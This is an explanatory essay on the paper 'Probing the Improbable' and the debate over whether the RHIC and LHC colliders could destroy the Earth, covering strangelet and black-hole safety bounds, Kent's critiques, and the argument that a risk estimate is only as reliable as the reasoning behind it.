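# "Probing the Improbable" and the risk from the Large Hadron Collider

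## The collider safety debate from 1999 to spring 2008

In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argue that an expert's probability for a catastrophe holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound. When the stated probability is very small, the chance of a flaw in the reasoning can matter far more than the probability itself. All three worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. Their test case was the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator that the European laboratory CERN had built near Geneva.

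"Probing the Improbable" joined a dispute that had started nine years earlier over a different machine. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, in New York State, was preparing to run the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei at close to the speed of light. That July *Scientific American* printed a reader's letter about black holes at Brookhaven. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied, and compared another hypothetical product of the collisions, the strangelet, to "ice-9", a science-fiction substance that freezes an ocean on contact. The *Sunday Times* ran the story the same month. Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, then asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the disaster scenarios.

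### The three scenarios and the cosmic ray argument

Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, sorted the fears into vacuum decay, black holes and strangelets.

Vacuum decay is possible only if empty space is not already in its lowest energy state. A violent enough disturbance might then push a small region into a lower state, and that region would expand at the speed of light, destroying whatever it reached.

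A collider might also squeeze enough energy into a small enough space to make a microscopic black hole. Using deliberately generous assumptions, Busza and colleagues estimated that gravity in a RHIC collision would have only 10⁻²² of the strength needed to form one. Theories with extra dimensions of space later made such black holes conceivable at the LHC. Physicists expected any that formed to evaporate at once, by a process that Stephen Hawking had predicted but nobody had observed. The fear was that one would instead be stable, stay inside the Earth and grow.

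Most of the early debate concerned strangelets, which are hypothetical small lumps of strange matter. Atomic nuclei consist of up and down quarks, and strange matter would also contain strange quarks. In 1984 Edward Witten suggested that strange matter might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A positively charged strangelet would gather electrons and sit in the wall of the machine like an exotic atom. If the charge were negative, the strangelet would pull in the nearest nucleus, absorb it, capture electrons until its charge was negative again, and repeat. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) describes how this process would end. The strangelet would sink to the centre of the Earth once it reached about 0.3 billionths of a gram, and the planet would eventually be reduced to a ball about 100 metres in radius.

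This could happen only if strange matter were stable in bulk, tiny lumps of it lasted long enough to do harm, a collision of heavy nuclei could make such a lump, and the lump's most stable charge were negative. Busza and colleagues thought each of these conditions unlikely.

The standard answer to all three fears is the cosmic ray argument. Cosmic rays, which are nuclei and other particles crossing space at very high energies, have struck the Moon, the stars and one another for billions of years. If such collisions could destroy a planet or a star, we should see the damage. The committee estimated that iron nuclei had hit iron on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times at the energies most likely to make strangelets. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years.

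The weak point of the cosmic-ray argument is the speed of the collision products. When a cosmic ray hits a nucleus at rest on the Moon, the products usually fly off at close to the speed of light, and a strangelet moving that fast would almost certainly break up before it came to rest. In a collider, two beams meet head-on with equal and opposite momentum, so a product can emerge slowly, survive and settle. Critics of the LHC later argued that, similarly, a black hole made by a cosmic ray would pass straight through the Earth, while one made in a collider might stay.

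### The Brookhaven bounds

Dar and colleagues, theorists at CERN, looked for natural collisions that do leave slow products. Two cosmic rays of nearly equal energy occasionally collide head-on in interstellar space. A dangerous strangelet produced this way would drift, end up in the gas of a new star and eventually convert the star, releasing a burst of energy that astronomers would take for a supernova.

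If each RHIC collision has a probability *p* of making a slow strangelet, the density of strangelets in space would reach about 10⁻⁴¹*p* per cubic centimetre over ten billion years. A star like the Sun forms from some 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres of gas, so it would contain 10¹⁶*p* strangelets on average. A galaxy of 25 billion stars would then lose 2.5 × 10¹⁶*p* stars a year. Such a galaxy has fewer than five supernovae per thousand years, and the three physicists allowed that strangelets might cause half that many, which gives *p* < 10⁻¹⁹. At 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, the risk is below 2 in a billion per year, or 2 in 100 million over RHIC's planned ten years. People later quoted this figure in public as "1 in 50 million".

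If the conversion of a star were too slow to look like a supernova, the bound would be a hundred times weaker. The bound was also much weaker for the LHC, because its lead collisions would reach about thirty times RHIC's energy and cosmic rays of that energy are rarer. Dar and colleagues estimated that this reduced the safety margin by a factor of 53,000, which implies an upper bound on the LHC's risk of around 1 in 10,000 per year. They advised finding a better argument before CERN ran the experiment, and noted that the margin would grow by eleven orders of magnitude if iron nuclei make strangelets as readily as lead does.

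The Brookhaven committee relied more on theory, but it also drew bounds from the Moon. The strength of these bounds depended on which lunar collisions were similar enough to gold hitting gold at RHIC. The bound is excellent if iron hitting iron at lower energy is similar enough, but there is no bound if the (comparison) requires a very heavy nucleus hitting iron at RHIC's energy. In the first version of its report, the committee wrote that two intermediate cases left "a comfortable margin of error". One of those cases implied an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth.

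Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, objected, and the committee rewrote the report. The revised version of 2000 tightened the Moon bounds by a factor of ten and dropped the reassuring descriptions. "We do not attempt to decide what is an acceptable upper limit," Busza and colleagues wrote. They also conceded that a contrived enough strangelet could evade all their bounds. It would have to be produced only at rest relative to the centre of mass of the two colliding nuclei, so that none survived on the Moon, and last longer than a ten-millionth of a second but much less than the millions of years a star takes to form. Such a strangelet would decay harmlessly in space but still be dangerous at Brookhaven.

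### Kent's critique

Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, wrote openly as devil's advocate. He listed further loopholes: perhaps only collisions between gold nuclei produce strangelets in any number, or perhaps a strangelet in space picks up speed from its own decay products and breaks apart. His general point, which matters more here, is that no observation yields a bound without some theory, so anyone who claims the risk is below some number needs at least that much confidence in every assumption behind the claim. Nobody had shown such confidence at the level of one in a million, let alone one in 50 million.

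In a second paper, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) set the loopholes aside and asked how well the bounds would support a case for safety if they were valid. A risk bound is an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. Kent wrote that the true risk is zero if current theory is right. But anyone who argues for safety from the bound alone has to ask whether they would go ahead if they knew the risk was equal to the bound. To illustrate this, he multiplied each bound by the world's population, then about six billion, to get expected deaths. The table shows this calculation for the revised Moon bounds and the supernova bounds.

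| Evidence | Ceiling on the risk over ten years | Expected deaths at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Moon: iron on iron, lower energy | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Moon: very heavy nuclei on iron, lower energy | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Moon: iron on iron, RHIC energy | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Moon: very heavy nuclei on iron, RHIC energy | no bound | no bound |
| Supernovae (Dar and colleagues), fast conversion | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
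| Supernovae (Dar and colleagues), slow conversion | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |

No government would license a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 members of the public. On the usual assumption that society is averse to risk, a 2-in-100-million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad. Kent then compared this with a standard from Britain's National Radiological Protection Board, which expected managers of nuclear waste sites to keep reducing a hazard until its annual risk was below one in a million, for accidents that might kill about five people. Scaling that standard up to six billion deaths gives a limit near 10⁻¹⁵ per year. If humanity could otherwise maintain its population for the billion years the Earth has left, counting those future lives lowers the limit to 10⁻²².

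In a note added in 2015, Kent offered a guess about how good physicists had come to call a risk of 1 in 10,000 comfortable. If disaster at RHIC were nearly certain, cosmic rays would have made 10,000 or more dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be around e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or effectively zero. If the risk at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, however, the expected number on the Moon would be one. The Moon would then have a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of surviving, so its survival is hardly evidence against a risk of that size.

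Some of the replies were poor. Alvaro De Rújula, who led CERN's panel, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population, although this is the standard way to calculate expected deaths. People involved in policy at both laboratories discussed an "asteroid test", under which a man-made extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about one in a billion per year. Kent replied that an unavoidable danger does not normally justify adding an avoidable one.

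The committee's own reply, by Busza and colleagues, was better. It held that theory excluded the danger without the bounds, because several independent and robust arguments would all have to be wrong for the danger to be real. Kent did not dispute this and called it a possibly defensible position, though not the one Brookhaven had put to the public. His critique therefore shows that the bounds alone could not establish that RHIC was safe, but it leaves open whether RHIC was dangerous. Without the bounds, the case for safety depended on theoretical arguments, and nobody had estimated the probability that they were wrong.

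### The observation selection effect

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, found a different gap, an observation selection effect. The Earth's survival for more than four billion years does not show that planet-killing events are rare, because only observers whose planet has survived can look back at its history. Even if such events were common, the few remaining observers would still see an unbroken past. The problem is most serious for vacuum decay, because the standard safety argument, which Piet Hut and Martin Rees made in 1983, took our own existence as evidence that cosmic rays had never triggered it.

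For most scenarios, Tegmark and Bostrom could use evidence from objects whose destruction we would have survived. The other planets still have their masses, and some stars are more than ten billion years old. Vacuum decay gives no such evidence, because nobody could see it coming before it destroyed them, so they used the date of the Earth's formation instead. If catastrophes strike at an average interval τ, the chance that a region of space lasts until time *t* is e^(−*t*/τ). When τ is short, nearly all observers live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, and they calculated that this rules out any τ below 1.1 billion years with 99.9% confidence. Using the Brookhaven report's figure of at least a thousand natural triggers for every artificial one, they calculated that the risk from accelerators was at most 10⁻¹² per year, which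 they called "reassuringly small".

Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, replied that the method contains a fundamental error. The exponential factor counts catastrophes from before the planet existed, yet a strangelet or an asteroid cannot destroy a planet that has not formed. If the danger begins only when the planet forms, its formation date gives no information about the risk. That seems right for strangelets and black holes but wrong for vacuum decay, which would prevent later planets from forming as surely as it destroyed existing ones. Vacuum decay is also the risk for which Tegmark and Bostrom most need the argument. Kent's other objection affects the final number more. On the most conservative assumptions in the Brookhaven report, the factor is ten, not a thousand, which would put the ceiling at 10⁻¹⁰ per year,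 or 0.6 expected deaths annually.

### The exchange of April 2008

By the spring of 2008 the LHC was months from starting, and its opponents had sued in the United States. Sandberg wrote *Extinction Risks and Particle Physics* for Practical Ethics, the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre. He accepted Tegmark and Bostrom's correction and then weighed the risk against the benefits, which was the kind of case Kent had said was missing. He credited Ord with the original version of the argument.

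Let *P* be the chance that the collider destroys humanity, *N* the total value of human life if nobody runs it, and *X* the factor by which a safe run improves that value. Running it is worth (1 − *P*) × *N* × *X* on average, because the disaster leaves nothing. Not running it is worth *N*. The *N* cancels, and running the machine comes out ahead when

*X* > 1/(1 − *P*).

For a one-in-a-billion risk, *X* need only exceed about 1.000000001. Sandberg thought physics easily exceeded this threshold through its contributions to electronics and medical imaging, and through the World Wide Web, which began at CERN. Including future generations doesn't change the result as long as they share in the benefit. One reader replied that the real alternative was to run the collider later, after more thought about the risks. It is much harder to see what people in the far future would lose from that delay.

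The philosopher Nicholas Shackel reached the same inequality but drew the opposite conclusion. In a comment, he first argued that the experiment would have to more than double all the goodness in the world to be justified. Sandberg pointed out that by this rule even a perfectly safe action would have to do so, and Shackel agreed that he had counted the total twice. *Three arguments against turning the Large Hadron Collider on* corrected the condition but applied it to a single week of running. That week would have to add more than a billionth to all present and future goodness, and Shackel did not find that credible.

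Sandberg and Shackel disagreed about what to include in *X*. Sandberg counted a century of spin-offs from physics and compared them with the lives of people in that century. Shackel counted only the collider's own marginal contribution and compared it with everything good that will ever happen. Shackel's comparison is better for someone deciding whether to turn the collider on, but he simply assumed a risk of one billionth per week. If one billionth is the risk of the whole programme, the benefit needed to justify each week is hundreds of times smaller, and neither man could measure a benefit that small.

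Shackel had two further arguments that did not depend on the size of the benefit. He wrote that even the prospect of doubling all goodness would not justify a 50% chance of losing it, so a positive expected value is not enough. He also argued that nobody should take an avoidable risk of total destruction. Sandberg objected that every new or large undertaking, such as trying to cure a disease, carries some minute risk of total destruction. Shackel then narrowed his rule to known hazards of unknown probability, and Sandberg asked what makes a hazard "known" when anyone can invent a theory that predicts disaster.

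In his contribution, *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*, Ord questioned the *P* that both of them had taken as given. He argued that the official calculations give the chance of disaster assuming the underlying physics is correct. A physicist in the 1880s would have said with full confidence that an experiment had zero chance of curving space and time. Today's physicists know that their theories are incomplete, because relativity and quantum mechanics do not fit together, and they have spent more than three billion euros on the LHC to learn more. Ord concluded that the real probability was impossible to calculate but "much higher than the stated odds".

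He carelessly quoted "1 in 50 million" for the LHC, when that figure was the bound for RHIC. Dar and colleagues had designed the bound to depend as little as possible on the theory of heavy-ion collisions. It is also an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate that could prove too low. Still, it rests on assumptions about how strangelets behave, and Kent had already asked how sure anyone could be of those.

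Sandberg asked what CERN's risk assessment should contain instead. Ord said that it should be honest about how reliable the published numbers were, and that outside scientists should be invited to attack the analysis. He did not want a precise number. Sandberg called the point "simple but important" in *More LHC Philosophy, This Time with Demons*, a 15 April post on his own blog, and added that it was not clear what the right kind of estimate would be.

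## The 2008 argument: a risk figure holds only if its reasoning is sound

Three months after the April exchange, Ord presented his point about stated odds in a talk written with Hillerbrand and Sandberg. He gave it at the Future of Humanity Institute's conference on global catastrophic risks, held in Oxford from 17 to 20 July 2008. Arnon Dar, who had helped derive the supernova bound for RHIC, spoke there the day before Ord. The paper followed as a preprint in October 2008, and the *Journal of Risk Research* published it in March 2010. The argument seems to have changed little between the talk and the journal, since the two abstracts are almost word for word the same and the talk already used the collider as its test case.

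According to a summary on the Oxford Martin School's website, Ord and colleagues concluded that the LHC's risks "are larger than the official estimates". The paper's claims are more cautious, and it gives no probability of its own for a disaster.

### The formula

Let X mean that the catastrophe occurs and A that the report's argument is sound. Experts who calculate a probability for X assume their argument is sound, so their estimate is P(X|A), the probability of X given A. Someone deciding whether to go ahead needs P(X), the probability of catastrophe whether or not the argument is sound.

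Since the argument must be either sound or flawed, P(X) is the probability of "X and A" plus the probability of "X and not-A". The probability that two things are both true equals the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. This gives the paper's central formula:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not-A)P(not-A)

The first term is the stated estimate, very slightly reduced. The second is the probability that the argument is flawed, P(not-A), multiplied by the probability of catastrophe if it is, P(X|not-A). Safety reports usually give neither probability.

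Suppose a report puts a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it does, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. Then

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the stated estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. The table keeps both guesses at one in a thousand and varies the stated estimate.

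| Stated estimate | Overall probability | Overall divided by stated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.99% | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 2 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million | 1,000,000 |

When a risk estimate is well below one in a million, its exact value hardly matters. Lowering it from a billionth to a trillionth achieves almost nothing unless the extra work also makes a flaw in the reasoning less likely.

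When an argument puts a risk at 10% and has a 0.1% chance of being flawed, allowing for that chance barely changes the estimate. The overall probability would be 9.99% if a flawed argument meant no danger at all, and 10.09% if it meant certain disaster. People can therefore usually ignore the problem in everyday risk assessment. Ord and colleagues call an estimate "suspect", not wrong, when the chance of a flaw is much larger than the estimate.

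### Theory, model and calculation

"Probing the Improbable" distinguishes three places where a risk argument can fail: the background scientific theory, the model that applies the theory to the particular case, and the calculation.

"Probing the Improbable" gives Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth as an example of a theory failure. Kelvin calculated how long the planet would have taken to cool to its present state and got 20 to 40 million years, less than a hundredth of the true age. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats the rock from within. Leaving it out today would count as a model failure, because the theory now exists. Kelvin's own error may also have been a model failure. In 1895 the engineer John Perry objected that Kelvin had assumed heat moves through the Earth's interior only by conduction, and that the planet could be far older if material in the interior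 flows. Geophysicists have since argued that this assumption contributed more to Kelvin's error than the missing radioactivity.

The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1 March 1954 is a clearer example of model failure. Its designers at Los Alamos expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the nuclear physics well enough, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, an ingredient of the fuel. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. The case is useful because the designers were expert physicists who knew the stakes were high.

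A standard example of a calculation error is the Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost in 1999. One program gave the effect of the thrusters in pound-force seconds and another read the numbers as newton-seconds, so the probe came in too low over Mars.

If T, M and C mean that the theory, the model and the calculation are each adequate, then

P(A) = P(T)P(M|T)P(C).

The middle factor is conditional because a model's adequacy depends on the theory behind it, as Kelvin's case shows. The probability of C is not conditional because the paper assumes that calculation errors are independent of the theory and the model. If the three factors are 99.9%, 99% and 99.5%, for example, the argument has a 98.4% chance of being sound and a 1.6% chance of being flawed.

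The independence assumption is doubtful, since a complicated model gives more opportunities for slips. The paper also describes expectation bias, the tendency to reach the answer one hopes for, which could affect both the model and the arithmetic. But the assumption makes little difference to the total. If all the failures occurred in the same few reports, the failure rate in this example would fall from 1.6% to 1%, the rate of the weakest part.

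Risk analysts more often distinguish parameter uncertainty (doubt about a model's inputs) from model uncertainty (doubt about its form). Ord and colleagues prefer their own division because the usual one leaves out mistakes in calculation and does not separate a badly applied theory from a false one. The usual division also encourages analysts to think they have covered their uncertainty once they have used the most pessimistic values compatible with the data, even though those values do not help if the equation is wrong.

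### How often arguments fail

The paper cites recorded error rates, mostly from medicine, to show that one in a thousand is not too high a guess for P(not-A). Biomedical journals had retracted about 6.3 papers per 100,000. Many bad papers are never retracted, and a 2007 model by Murat Cokol and colleagues implied that between 0.1% and 1% of papers should have been. Hospital studies had found drug-dosing error rates of 1% to 2%. A 2004 survey of *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had found that in about 11% of statistical results, the p-value (a measure of how surprising the data would be if there were no real effect) did not match the test result printed beside it.

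The 11% figure needs the most care. *Error in statistical tests of error in statistical tests* (Jeng, 2006) showed that the survey's other main finding, about the last digits of published numbers, came from misusing a statistical test. The finding of mismatched p-values, 21 out of 181 in *Nature*, still stands, but Jeng thought many of the mismatches were minor. Three came from a single small table that printed "0.001" where "less than 0.001" was presumably meant. A much larger count, *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, also found mostly minor errors, with 9.7% of p-values inconsistent but only 1.4% grossly so. But because an article contains many p-values, 12.9% of articles had at least one gross inconsistency. The rate per article is the better guide for a risk argument, since one bad step can be enough to undermine the conclusion.

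Retraction rates have risen steeply since the 2007 estimate. *Characteristics of retracted research papers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* counted 14,717 retractions among 24.5 million papers indexed in PubMed between 1999 and 2022, or 6 in 10,000, nearly ten times the older raw figure. The annual rate passed 0.2% in 2022, according to *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens* (2025). *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries* (Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the rate doubles about every five years and finds that it varies strongly by field.

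The current retraction rate does not show that scientific reasoning has become ten times worse, because journals also retract papers for fraud, and a risk analyst wants the rate of honest error. In a sample of 181 retracted papers with Latin American authors, *Characteristics of retracted biomedical research papers from Latin American institutions* attributed 63% to misconduct and 21.5% to error. If that 21.5% held everywhere, which is a large assumption, the current rate of honest error would be a little over 1 in 10,000. This would be a minimum, because it excludes errors that nobody has caught or that journals have let stand.

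None of this applies neatly to physics. A nurse measuring a dose is not much like a committee of theorists writing a safety report, and retractions for faked images have no obvious counterpart there. But a safety report may depend on dozens of steps, any of which could be wrong, and physicists cannot test its conclusion by experiment.

The little direct evidence from physics is not reassuring. Kent had found misstated probabilities in successive versions of the RHIC safety papers, though these may have been typesetting slips. Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, rewrote a widely cited 2006 particle physics paper in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The paper's main theorem gave a condition for a certain kind of energy function to have a lower limit. Tooby-Smith found a function that meets the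 condition but has no lower limit, so the theorem is false. He had picked the paper because he expected it to be correct, and it was among the first research papers in physics that anyone had tried to check this way. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), a test of AI models on research calculations in theoretical physics, assessors in several cases marked a model's answer wrong and then discovered subtle errors in the experts' own solutions.

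A one-in-a-thousand chance of error therefore looks reasonable for an ordinary published argument in physics, and probably too low for a calculation that nobody has rechecked. The chance should be lower for a safety report that many hostile readers have studied. Any estimate of how much lower is a guess, because nobody has a large sample of such reports with a known number of failures.

### Objections

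A flaw in an argument might mean that the experts overstated the danger, so it may seem unfair to count doubt only against them. The formula does allow for this. Rearranging it gives

P(X) − P(X|A) = P(not-A) × [P(X|not-A) − P(X|A)],

so the overall risk exceeds the stated estimate only when the residual risk does. But when the stated estimate is one in a billion, errors that overstated the danger can lower the figure by at most one billionth, while errors in the other direction can raise it by far more.

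"Probing the Improbable" requires that the probability of the argument being flawed, multiplied by the risk if it is, be small enough for the stakes. It does not require certainty, so a report can be good enough even though some doubt always remains. The paper also accepts that people can correctly estimate tiny probabilities. It borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, who pointed out that nobody could run a lottery if nobody could correctly predict probabilities below one in a million. The formula leaves lottery odds almost unchanged because, even if the draw turns out to be unfair, an ordinary ticket-holder has no reason to think that it favours their ticket. Their chance of winning is about the same whether or not the reasoning was sound.

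The best-known objection is that the argument would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that where there is no plausible mechanism for disaster, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to cause one, so the expected losses cancel. This reply works for the pencil, but it depends heavily on the word "plausible". Sandberg had pressed Shackel on the same point in April, when he asked what makes a hazard "known". Physicists had described in print how a strangelet might consume the Earth, which puts a collider in a different class from a pencil. But they had also explained why they did not believe it would happen, and the paper has no rule for how credible a mechanism must be before the expected losses no longer cancel.

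The argument also applies to itself, as its authors say openly. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take stated estimates at face value. For the report that claimed one in a billion, the overall figure is then

(0.9 × 10⁻⁹) + (0.1 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 10⁻⁷,

which is still a hundred times the stated estimate. A reader would have to be about 99.9% sure that the method is mistaken before the correction shrank to a factor of two. The reply is sound as far as it goes, but it takes the revised figure of one in a million as given. A critic who accepts the formula can still reject the numbers that went into it.

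### The residual risk

P(X|not-A) is the number most open to challenge, and the authors concede that it is the hardest to estimate. The worked example used one in a thousand only as an illustration. If the value had been one in a billion, the overall risk would have stayed at one in a billion, no matter how likely the argument was to fail.

The difficulty is that a flawed proof of safety is not evidence of danger. A proof can be wrong even when its conclusion is true, as happened in the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof runs to about 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) reports that a computer-checked version exposed 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the theorem is true but its proof was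 wrong. Likewise, a physicist who finds a hole in a safety argument loses one reason for confidence and must rely on whatever others there are. P(X|not-A) is the probability that those other reasons support, and it may be very small if they are strong.

The residual risk also depends on what counts as a flaw. If P(not-A) includes every misprint and dropped factor of two, it may well be several per cent, but most such errors don't change the danger, so the residual risk must be correspondingly low. Tooby-Smith's false theorem is a harmless error of this kind, because it fails only in borderline cases and he expects little effect on later work. If P(not-A) covers only flaws on the scale of Castle Bravo, where the omission bore directly on the hazard, a higher residual risk makes sense, but the medical error rates are then weak evidence of how common such flaws are. Combining the high failure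 rate from the first definition with the high residual risk from the second overstates the danger. The paper refers to "serious" errors, but its evidence includes both kinds.

This weakens the worked example more than it weakens the formula. Anyone who wants to rely on an estimate of one in a billion still has to argue that the residual risk is very low.

### Remedies

The paper ends with advice on making arguments less likely to fail, such as preferring methods with testable predictions. For example, a model of asteroid impacts also predicts how often small asteroids should strike, which astronomers can check against the impact record. This helps little when the feared event has no smaller, more common version.

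"Probing the Improbable" describes independent replication of the calculations as the most effective way to remove many errors. Computer-checked proof is the strictest form of replication, but it checks only the calculation, not the theory or the model. Even the statement being checked can be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that the computer accepts as well-formed and that looks right to a casual reader, but is false because the natural numbers in Lean include zero.

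To guard against errors of theory and model, a risk assessment needs separate arguments that reach the same conclusion in different ways. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. But arguments in the same field tend to share assumptions. If both rest on a premise that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false, the chance that both fail is at least 1 in 10,000, and adding a third argument with the same premise does not lower that minimum.

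In the last proposal, from the physicist Francesco Calogero, a "blue" team tries to assess the risk objectively, a "red" team of devil's advocates tries to show that the danger is real, and the two criticise each other over several rounds. Ord and colleagues thought that methods like these could often reduce the probability of error by several orders of magnitude, but had no measurements to support this. At Brookhaven, Kent had done the red team's work alone and uninvited, and only after the committee had published its report.

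## The Large Hadron Collider as the test case, and the replies

CERN's safety case for the LHC came out in June 2008, four months before the preprint of "Probing the Improbable". The CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano helped write both of its main documents: a long study of black holes, co-written with Steven Giddings of the University of California, Santa Barbara, and the report of CERN's five-member safety group, which relied on that study.

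### The safety case of June 2008

A collider can make black holes only if space has extra dimensions that make gravity strong at the collider's energies. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, assumed that such dimensions exist and asked what else would have to be true for the black holes to be dangerous.

To do harm, the black hole would first have to survive. It would form from ordinary particles and have no conserved property that ordinary matter lacks, so quantum mechanics allows it to decay back into ordinary particles. They expected this to take about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. The argument does not depend on Hawking's original derivation, which they admitted relies on doubtful assumptions.

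A black hole that survived would usually carry an electric charge, because the quarks that formed it are charged. Charged objects lose energy steadily as they pass through matter, so a charged black hole made by a cosmic ray would stop inside the Earth if its mass were below about 7 TeV (the LHC's design energy is 14 TeV), and inside the Sun if it were heavier. The Earth and the Sun have both survived billions of years of such collisions. A black hole might shed its charge by creating pairs of particles nearby, but this process depends on much the same quantum principles as Hawking radiation. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory that allowed this process but blocked Hawking radiation, though they could not rule out such a theory.

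That left black holes that are both stable and neutral. Those made by cosmic rays would fly straight through the Earth and the Sun, so the survival of these bodies doesn't show that such black holes are safe. Most of those made at the LHC would escape too, but a few might be slow enough to stay. Giddings and Mangano calculated how fast a trapped one could grow. The rate depends on the crossover radius, the distance below which the extra dimensions make gravity stronger than Newton's law predicts. If this radius is less than about 200 angstroms (an atom is a few angstroms across), growth would take longer than the Sun's remaining lifetime. If it is larger, the Earth might last only tens or hundreds of thousands of years.

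For these larger radii they turned to white dwarfs, burnt-out stars with about the Sun's mass in the volume of the Earth. A white dwarf is dense enough to stop a neutral black hole, which would then consume the star about 19,000 times faster than it would consume the Earth. Astronomers know of suitable white dwarfs more than a billion years old. Their survival rules out dangerous black holes for any crossover radius above about 15 angstroms.

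Both arguments apply between 15 and 200 angstroms. The errors in the two limits would have to multiply to a factor of about 13 to leave any radius that neither argument covers. Outside this range, the case depends on only one of them, with some support from neutron stars. That support is less certain because it requires either enough light nuclei among the highest-energy cosmic rays or a neutrino flux that nobody had yet measured.

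In the safety group's report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), Ellis, Giudice and colleagues added a new argument about strangelets. Data from RHIC fitted a model in which a heavy-ion collision acts like a furnace at 1.6 trillion degrees, far too hot for most strangelets to hold together. Collisions at the LHC would be at least as hot and would have a lower net density of protons and neutrons to build strangelets from, so the LHC should make fewer than RHIC. This partly supplied the better argument that Dar and colleagues had asked for in 1999. The same model also fitted RHIC's collisions of copper nuclei, which are close in size to iron nuclei. That supports using iron collisions on the Moon as a guide to gold collisions at RHIC.

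The section on vacuum decay was weaker because it used the universe's continued existence as evidence of safety. Tegmark and Bostrom had explained three years earlier why survivors cannot simply infer safety from their own survival.

Neither document gave a probability of disaster. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever" from black holes. The safety group went further and found "no basis for any conceivable threat from the LHC".

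### Applying the formula

Ord and colleagues approved of how Giddings and Mangano built their case, in which each argument covered some of the uncertainty left by the one before. Their sharpest numerical criticism was of Dar and colleagues' supernova argument about RHIC, in which they counted about 30 steps. If each step has a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance that the argument fails is about 0.3%. They wrote that this would "easily overshadow" the argument's bound of 2 in a billion per year.

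But the 0.3% is only the chance of argument failure, and it has to be multiplied by the residual risk before anyone can compare it with the bound. If the danger is practically zero when the argument is sound, the total exceeds 2 in a billion only when

P(X|not-A) > (2 × 10⁻⁹) / 0.003 ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁷,

or about 7 in 10 million. A strangelet disaster requires four unlikely conditions. If they were independent and each had a 3% chance of holding, the residual risk would be 8 in 10 million, almost exactly at the threshold. So the supernova argument could have a 0.3% chance of failure and the bound could still be about right. Whether it is depends on how much confidence the theory of strangelets deserves.

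Ord and colleagues also pointed out that RHIC had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed the selection effect in its safety case. This is good evidence that experts can miss a flaw in an important argument. But the corrected upper bound on the risk was still only 10⁻¹² per year, so the example gives no reason to think the residual risk is high.

For the LHC there was no official probability to correct, so they worked backwards from the risk that society might accept. Let *l* be the acceptable number of expected deaths. With a world population of 6.5 billion,

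6.5 × 10⁹ × P(X) ≤ *l*.

P(X) is at least as large as the part of it that comes from flawed arguments, which gives

P(X|not-A) × P(not-A) ≤ 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ × *l*.

"Probing the Improbable" gives an example with a limit of 1,000 expected deaths and a 1-in-10,000 chance that the safety argument fails. To stay within that limit, the chance of disaster if the argument fails has to be below 0.15%. The paper calls it "overly bold" to assume so low a figure without a substantial argument for it.

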